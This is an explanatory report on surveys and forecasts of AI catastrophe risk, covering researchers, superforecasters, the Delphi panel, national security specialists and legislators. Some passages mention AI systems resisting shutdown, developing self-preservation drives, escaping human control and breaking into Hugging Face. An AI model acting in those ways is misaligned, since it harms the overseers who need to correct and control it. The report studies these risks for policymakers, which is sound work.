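A poll at Harvard University suggests that estimates could depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk, the organisers asked their audience an adapted version of the 2023 question. The mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend, but the organisers had also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and more than two years had passed, so it is unclear how much each of these contributed to the difference.

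AI Impacts published a new analysis of the 2023 answers in December 2024 and an explanation of its methods in October 2025. In March 2026 the Harvard researchers were still using the 2023 figures for comparison. The familiar "5%" is therefore what AI researchers thought in 2023, before most of the evidence described in earlier sections existed.

### One set of answers, two policies

The mean estimate (16.2%) is higher than the median (5%) because a minority of researchers gave very high answers, which hardly affect the median. For example, if five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0%, 1%, 1%, 3% and 45%, their median is 1% and their mean is 10%.

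The earlier discussion of precaution used an invented rule that was worth having only if the probability of catastrophe was above 2%. An official who used the median of the five answers would reject that rule, and one who used the mean would adopt it.

Both did the arithmetic correctly. If the fifth expert had said 90%, the mean would have risen to 19% and the median would not have changed, which is a good reason to prefer the median if an expert may be exaggerating. But an official who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the expected loss depends on it. The choice also matters in the real survey, because the researchers' median and mean fall on opposite sides of 10%, the point at which the weaker version of the rule broke even.

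### Forecasters who argued and did not converge

AI researchers have no special training in prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute has compared specialists with superforecasters. In its late 2022 tournament, both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, according to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A quarter of the specialists put the chance at 0.25% or below, and another quarter put it at 12% or above. Participants had months to persuade one another and could earn money by doing so, but the institute reported that few changed their minds.

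The institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with 11 worried specialists and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice after GPT-4, so their estimates depended partly on what they expected governments to do.

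Both groups also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR would find that AI systems could survive on their own and resist being switched off. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Incidents like those of 2026 are therefore unlikely to settle the argument, even though they involve the abilities the two groups had picked out.

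The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the worried group 40%, to severe harm from AI, including a large fall in population or in human well-being, within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was about the speed of change. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the others started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. Some of the sceptics also regarded a 1% risk as high, so they might have supported more precaution than readers would expect from their estimates. The exercise is weak evidence about experts in general, because it had only 22 participants and the worried ones came through referrals from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

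The closest thing to a current crowd estimate comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In March 2026 its users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). That matches the specialists' median of 2022, but the forecasters are different people, so the match is weak evidence that opinion has not changed.

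### A panel built to measure change

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a panel that repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The spring 2026 wave asked when AI would outperform all but the top 10% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, assuming that this happens this century. Superforecasters as a group expected the milestone slightly sooner than experts did, even though they had given much lower estimates of extinction risk in 2022. This suggests that low estimates of catastrophe do not have to rest on a belief that AI will progress slowly.

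The next wave, from 19 May to 10 June, covered risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* lists questions about financial losses from cybercrime, large economies sliding into authoritarianism, and a major government restricting the release of an AI model. Two days after the wave closed, the US Commerce Department issued the directive that took two Anthropic models offline. Such questions are useful because events can test the forecasts within months. For many of the questions, the institute also asked people to assume that AI would progress at a particular speed, which helps to separate how dangerous they think fast progress would be from how likely they think it is.

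The institute first reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, as quoted in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. It corrected its account after a reader noticed that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who thought rapid progress almost impossible could still answer 20% if they expected a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happened.

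### Are sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, proposed an explanation for the divide. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their views fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off. Others thought advanced systems would develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation, and might escape control.

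People in the first cluster tended to know less about ideas from safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Field inferred that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

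The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Another result looks stronger, but it rests on a small group. Only 15% of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest, but that 15% is about four people out of 26. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About a tenth of the sample worked on safety for a living, and most of them were contacted through the fellowship that funded the survey. This group knew these terms best and was by far the most worried.

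Field's own experiment is a better test of whether ignorance causes scepticism. Each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news article. The three texts about dangers changed opinions too little to distinguish the effect from chance. One short text is not much to read, but the sceptics in the institute's 2023 exercise worked for a median of 80 hours. By the end, they could summarise the other side's arguments well but had barely changed their estimates.

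People can also know an idea without knowing its technical name. About half of Field's respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, although most were unfamiliar with the term for that argument. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to blame their worry on ignorance.

Field's results on agreement are more useful to a policymaker. About 77% of respondents thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents held both views. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

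### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In the largest recent study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts about damage well short of extinction. They published the study in June 2026, but the experts answered between September and November 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and the break-ins of summer 2026.

They recruited people through direct invitations, recommendations from participants, professional networks and a public application form. Candidates needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. They invited 826 people directly or through recommendations, of whom 163, about one in five, took part. The other participants came through professional networks or the public form, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may well worry about it more than their colleagues do. Participants came from 37 countries, though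 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. Nine worked at frontier AI companies. All three rounds were completed by 214 people.

The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to weapons and misaligned AI. Experts rated only those they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad the harm might be by late 2030. Experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards and once assuming they would add "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

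The panel's average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if no new safeguards were adopted. With new safeguards, the estimate stayed above 10% for only five risks and did not fall below 5% for any.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
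| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive pressure to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm and inequality with unemployment. The figures are means, so a few very worried experts could have raised them, as in the example of the five experts. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

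The fall from one column to the next shows that experts thought sensible action would help a good deal, but it doesn't show which action. The team deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing law. Nobody rated particular policies for cost or effectiveness. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, attributes three conclusions to the experts: stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. The research team reasonably inferred these, but the experts did not vote on them.

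For nearly every risk, the experts placed the heaviest responsibility on developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought users and the wider public were the most exposed and should carry much less responsibility. Saeri and colleagues argue that this makes voluntary action insufficient, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the full disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit. The panel agreed less about priorities. When each expert could name three top concerns from the full list, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 27% of responses.

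### Why the Delphi figures look so high

The expert estimates of 5% in 2023 and more than 20% in 2025 describe different events, so they don't show that experts raised their estimate of the danger.

| Source | What would have to happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% (specialists), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
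| Earlier tournaments, cited by Saeri and colleagues | A far larger catastrophe, for example 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Delphi study, 2025 | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion lost, or comparable damage to society | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |

The financial threshold probably explains much of the difference. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot testers objected that it was too low, because, by some estimates, some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. Even at $100 billion, a very bad run of cyberattacks could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues say their figures agree with those on forecasting sites to within an order of magnitude, a loose standard that estimates of 20% and 2% would meet.

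The risks also can't be added together, because they overlap. If a model helped someone to build a biological weapon, the harm would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but only 10% if they were all the same event under different names. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and expect the risks to be correlated.

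### More agreement on thresholds than on probabilities

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead measured agreement on a remedy, thresholds for extra precautions. In autumn 2024 the researchers invited 379 experts, and 166 took part. Many belonged to an OECD expert network. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

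They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds (1.54). They also wanted thresholds that governments could enforce (1.46). They most firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43), which the Seoul commitments had more or less allowed a few months earlier. They did not want governments to set them alone either (−0.42).

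Agreement was weaker on more specific statements. Two of the most divisive were that some thresholds should be defined by training computation, as the EU and California do, and that crossing a capability threshold should lead to a pause in development. Respondents from companies leaned slightly against using computation to select models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the rest supported it (0.79). Company respondents were also less supportive of a requirement to notify an independent public body (0.50, compared with 1.33 for the rest).

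Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a bias in these results. They never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so an expert who thought them useless had few ways to say so. Still, experts who might have given very different probabilities of catastrophe agreed on outside verification. The Paris signatories of November 2026 promised to support it only "where appropriate".

### Should governments use the probabilities at all?

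Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates because they rest on personal judgement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from thousands of similar drivers, but there are no past AI takeovers to count. Astronomers can calculate the danger from asteroids because the physics is well understood, and no comparable theory covers technology and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer.

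A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and a second who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which of the two was better, because such rare events barely affect the scores. Under the same method, the penalty for underestimating a risk has no limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover. They think this leads to higher estimates, as does the fact that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it.

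They would still trust forecasts of measurable things, such as AI's effects on jobs, from people with a good record on similar questions.

One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, or that it would probably make things worse, as they also claim. The reader accepted their preference for policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, but wanted the policies to work if the risk were high as well. This is a good objection, and their answer is mainly political. They set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger because, they argue, whoever wants to limit other people's freedom has to justify it. Someone who would put the burden of proof on developers has no reason to accept that argument.

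A second reader pointed out that a forecaster's figure already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do, so an official can't use it to work out how much a policy would change the probability. Some worried forecasters, for example, lowered their estimates when politicians began to take an interest. If officials then did less because the estimates had fallen, they would remove the reason for the fall. Saeri and colleagues partly solved this by asking for estimates with and without safeguards, though asking about a named policy would work better than asking about "pragmatic" safeguards.

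Recent forecasts that could be checked have been wrong in both directions. Biology experts and superforecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory more than it did. Britain's AI Security Institute expected its hardest practice network to withstand AI attacks for much longer than it did. These errors don't show whether estimates of extinction risk are too high or too low, but they are a reason to doubt confident claims that expert forecasts are always too high.

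### Where individuals stand

The AI scientist Yann LeCun has put the probability of catastrophe below 0.01%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, and does not expect human-level AI until the 2040s or later. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about the limits of control, has put it at 99%, according to Field. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 9,900, which is too large to be sampling error, and their average would represent neither man's view.

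In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. His estimate included harm done by people, organisations and states using AI, so it is broader than the extinction figures. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have mentioned similar numbers. All three have kept building more powerful systems, which critics take as a sign that they don't mean what they say. They could equally believe that a rival would build the same systems less carefully.

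Some critics object to how the risk is framed more than to the estimates. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff for the view that stories about a superintelligent takeover distract the public and regulators from the economic and computing power a few companies already hold. The Delphi panel treated concentrated power as a potential catastrophe and rated it almost as highly as weapons, so concern about catastrophic risks need not mean neglecting concentrated power. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommends spending most time and money on more urgent harms, but argues that policymakers must understand the existential threat as AI approaches human ability.

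The clearest new alarm in 2026 came from people close to the technology. According to TheWrap, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced a resignation on social media in September and wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. The statement is worth taking seriously because Coxon had worked with some of those people, but it is a second-hand account of their views, and "could" is consistent with any probability from LeCun's estimate to Yampolskiy's. The commentary in TheWrap treated the odds as less important than why oversight was taking so long.

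## What officials and legislators themselves say, 2022 to 2026

Researchers have surveyed AI scientists and forecasters many times, but seldom officials or legislators. When Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues wrote *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), they knew of only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, mainly about uses such as self-driving cars and autonomous surgery. A handful of sources have appeared since, most covering a narrow group of people or a narrow set of questions.

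Politicians' beliefs, public statements and votes can also differ without anyone lying. A senator might privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, keep quiet because voters ask about jobs, and vote against a safety bill because it is poorly drafted. An anonymous survey is the best guide to the senator's belief. Speeches and signed statements show only what a politician is willing to say on the record.

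### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

For the study by Hatz and colleagues, the American non-profit CivicPulse surveyed random samples of people elected to govern counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. It collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The share of officials who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support grew from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, which halved the gap between the parties.

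The officials also became gloomier. In 2022 they were almost evenly split on AI's overall effect up to 2100, with 37% expecting it to be positive and 35% negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. Hatz and colleagues could not rule out causes other than ChatGPT. Each wave was also a separate sample, so the figures show a change in the group, not in particular people. But the researchers asked random samples the same questions both times, so the study is fairly good evidence that opinion had shifted.

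It barely covers extreme risk, however. Most officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) and to weaken data security (64%). None of the 17 effects they rated was an engineered epidemic, human extinction or a loss of control. The closest was war between great powers. 56% thought AI would make such a war more likely, and about a quarter said they could not judge. 72% supported rules to make sure AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", but such rules would cover a biased hiring program as well as a model that helps someone build a weapon.

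Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were consistently more supportive of regulation, even among officials who run similar towns. Just over half of all the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years, and they were probably right, since county boards have no say over how companies like OpenAI test their models.

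### 111 national security specialists

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked much more directly about catastrophe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the confidential answers of 111 people, 87% of whom work or have worked for the US government. They include former under secretaries, retired generals and former directors on the National Security Council staff. Those with government experience had typically served for ten years.

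IST did not try to find a representative sample. It sent 350 invitations through professional networks and people who had already taken part, and offered $150 for a completed survey. About 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the results represent officials who specialise in AI better than the average Pentagon official. The published figures also combine responses from serving officials, former officials and outside academics.

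The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in the project, campaigns on AI risk. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, unless scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions. The recruitment method probably creates more bias than the funding, because people who worry about AI have more reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about it.

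Respondents may have expected unusually fast progress. Their median date for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain was 2032, while experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel that spring gave a median of 2050 for a roughly similar milestone.

Some of the most striking results differ between the report and its publicity. The table compares the report's figures with one of its own headings, the press release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026), and a remark from the launch event quoted in Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

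| Subject | What respondents answered | How someone summarised it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of an AI-caused catastrophe, against the most they would accept | Of 56 people who gave both figures, 45% put the risk above their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% below | Heading in the report: "most" put it above |
| AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median probability of 33% | Press release: 33% expected it to happen |
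| AI raising the risk of biological weapons development | 33% said it already does, and 37% that it will within two to three years | Speaker at the launch: 70% said it already does, and 33% that it will within two to three years |
| Rules on AI cyber risks | 93% wanted some kind of standard; 26% chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors | Press release: 93% wanted mandatory regulation |

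IST's main finding was that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. IST defined a catastrophe as more than 10 million deaths before 2050, and 26% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. IST also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About a third said less than 1%, and 12% said 20% or more.

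Only about half the respondents gave a usable answer to both questions. The 61% whose risk estimate was "at or above" their limit come to about 34 people, less than a third of the whole sample. Nine of them chose the same range for both answers, so their estimate may have been slightly below their limit. That leaves about 25 people who clearly thought the danger was greater than society should accept. Many of the others could not or would not choose a figure, and 24% said they were too uncertain to set a limit. This uncertainty may matter more to a minister than the 61% figure.

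Even those who thought the risk was too high did not necessarily want to slow down. Asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% of the whole group wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety. This may be because 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among their top three concerns, and people with that fear may doubt that American restraint would make anyone safer.

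The median answer on loss of control was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. It is unclear how bad an event respondents had in mind. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe AI operating "outside human control", while the press release adds that there would be no way to regain it. Far more people gave a high probability to loss of control than to 10 million deaths, so many respondents must have thought that AI could get out of control without killing on that scale.

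IST closed the survey on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The answers are therefore a useful baseline, but nobody has yet published a second round to show whether the incidents changed these officials' minds.

Only 25 people, mostly weapons specialists, answered the biological questions, so the 70% who thought AI had raised the danger, or would within three years, were about 17 people. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who misquoted the split at the launch, was surprised by how much the respondents agreed. Hopkins hears less agreement from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

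In their written answers, most specialists accepted that AI can already help to design pathogens, but some thought design mattered much less than "the ability to actually grow pathogens in a lab", store them and spread them. The largest laboratory trial gives this view some support, because AI helped novices with practical work less than most experts had predicted. However, the trial tested novices, so it does not show what a state weapons programme could do with the same models.

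Respondents had the most confidence in testing as a way to prevent a catastrophe, and about three-quarters rated it four or five out of five. They rated international coordination lowest. Yet 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. Several mentioned that such agreements would be hard to enforce, but respondents may have thought they were worth attempting anyway.

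### Members of Congress

*What Washington Says About AGI* describes an attempt to assess the public statements on AI of every member of Congress for a few hundred dollars. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. One language model searched the web for each member's statements. A second model then scored the member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

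About 20 members of Congress, or 4%, appeared to take AGI seriously. The published list has ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. Awareness of AGI therefore did not follow party lines, but worry about its dangers did to some extent. The author described nine of the ten Democrats as at least partly concerned about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans. The other six Republicans talked mainly about losing a race to China. These groups are small, and the author admitted that the chart of concern about existential risk looked "mostly like noise".

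The scores are only a rough guide for other reasons too. The first model found no substantial quotations on AI from 151 members, whose silence could mean ignorance, indifference or caution. The author spot-checked scores and found them reasonable, but did not report a comparison with human raters. Scores also become outdated when a member learns something new or a party changes its position.

Such a list can miss some legislators' concerns. Senator Elissa Slotkin is listed as worried mostly about China, but in March 2026 she introduced a bill to limit the Pentagon's use of AI for killing, spying on Americans and nuclear weapons. The label isn't exactly wrong, since the bill deals with military use, but it would be a poor guide to how she might vote on limits. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, isn't on the list. In April he asked a panel of experts whether, in the AI race, "we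 might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

Crane spoke at a roundtable held by a House Oversight subcommittee on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story on Representative Dave Min's website, reports anxiety in both parties. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, hoped AI would cure diseases but said of Congress, "I don't have faith in this institution".

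The discussion got little publicity, but a journalist quoted the members by name, so it is better evidence of what they will say publicly than of what they privately think. Most of their worries were about lesser harms, such as fake pornographic images, energy use and federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

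### British and Canadian legislators

Polls of British MPs have mostly been about ordinary uses of AI. For Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), YouGov questioned 108 MPs in May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit. While 44% were optimistic about AI, only 23% felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. The poll covered jobs, fairness and uses such as financial scoring. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that 67% of MPs in another YouGov poll for Appraise were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content.

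A better-known figure comes from ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence. Since December 2024 its staff have been briefing British politicians and asking them to sign a statement. The number of signatories passed 100 in December 2025, according to The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. It had reached 125 by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by members of a community that works with ControlAI. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That means about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, had signed.

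A politician could sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* without personally believing that extinction is likely or wanting the ban that ControlAI itself seeks, so the number of signatories does not show how many hold either view. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They say superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask Britain to deliver the binding regulation it has promised.

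Baroness Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, calls the risk existential. But in an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), she also complained that Britain was "being left behind when it comes to AI development" and wanted much more investment in British AI. So supporting the campaign doesn't imply wanting to slow AI down in general.

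About half of the politicians who met ControlAI's staff and were not already supporters signed afterwards. This suggests that many legislators had no settled opinion, though those who agreed to a meeting may have been the most open to persuasion. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says most lawmakers have never heard of the risk. The group has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits with how poorly informed British MPs and local American officials said they felt.

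The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* goes further and calls for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers support the campaign. The German version named only one supporter in April 2026, and its text still called on Canada to negotiate the agreement, so it provides almost no evidence about opinion in the Bundestag.

A letter of 11 September is the most useful British evidence from after the July break-ins. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on building superintelligence in Britain and to seek an international agreement. A ban is a much stronger demand than the one in the campaign's statement.

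The government did not support the bill to impose the ban. Yet 12 days later its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council that the company heads warning of disaster were right. A junior technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, had been more measured in January, writing that advanced AI "could lead to serious security risks" in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers have to defend agreed government policy in public, so readers can't tell from either remark how likely the minister personally thinks a catastrophe is. Former ministers can speak more freely, which may be one reason so many of them signed the letter.

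### Where belief, speech and votes diverge

IST said in its press release that strong private agreement on mandatory rules has not led to broad public calls for them. That is plausible, because serving officials can rarely criticise their own government openly. But the agreement IST describes is among the 42 people who answered the cyber questions, only about a quarter of whom chose mandatory federal requirements for every sector. IST also did not compare its respondents' confidential answers with their public statements.

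Beliefs and votes do match on one issue, the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the IST survey, 96% said that only humans should make that decision. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out a proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. A rule on launch decisions is about as easy to pass as AI legislation gets, since nearly everyone agrees with it and it costs AI companies almost nothing.

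Rules on frontier models are harder to agree on. A commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* who had recently started working in politics wrote that a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it, using some flaw in each as an excuse. To test this, a researcher would need to compare members' statements with a series of votes on extreme risk, but legislators have often discussed the subject where no vote could follow. For example, MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where, according to Parallel Parliament's *Westminster Hall* (2025), nobody can call a vote on the topic.

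In Britain, support seems to shrink as the request becomes more concrete. About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by May 2026. In March, only 11 had sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and the Commons had not considered it by early May. The comparison is imperfect, because an amendment doesn't need many sponsors and some supporters may never have been asked. A recorded vote would be a much better measure of support.

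Fear of voters does not explain the silence very well. MLex's *Twice as many in UK see AI as economic risk* (2025) reports a September 2025 poll for the Tony Blair Institute in which 59% of Britons saw AI as a risk to national security. YouGov (2026) found that 47% of American adults were "concerned" about advances in AI. But these polls measure general unease, and a legislator may reasonably doubt that such unease would change anyone's vote.

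It is possible to survey large numbers of national policymakers. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* describes a survey by the consultancy Penta Group of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Six in ten used AI every day, and 27% said it informed their view of a topic. The reported questions were about AI use, but a similar survey could ask how likely policymakers think a catastrophe is and which remedies they would support.

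None of these surveys or counts includes officials from China, and none has usable data on India, Japan, France or the European Commission. In its published framework, China accepts that people could lose control of AI, and its diplomats call for cooperation at the UN. The state approved these positions for publication, and they don't show how many Chinese officials privately agree, how likely those officials think a loss of control is, or whether they would slow down a Chinese company to prevent it.
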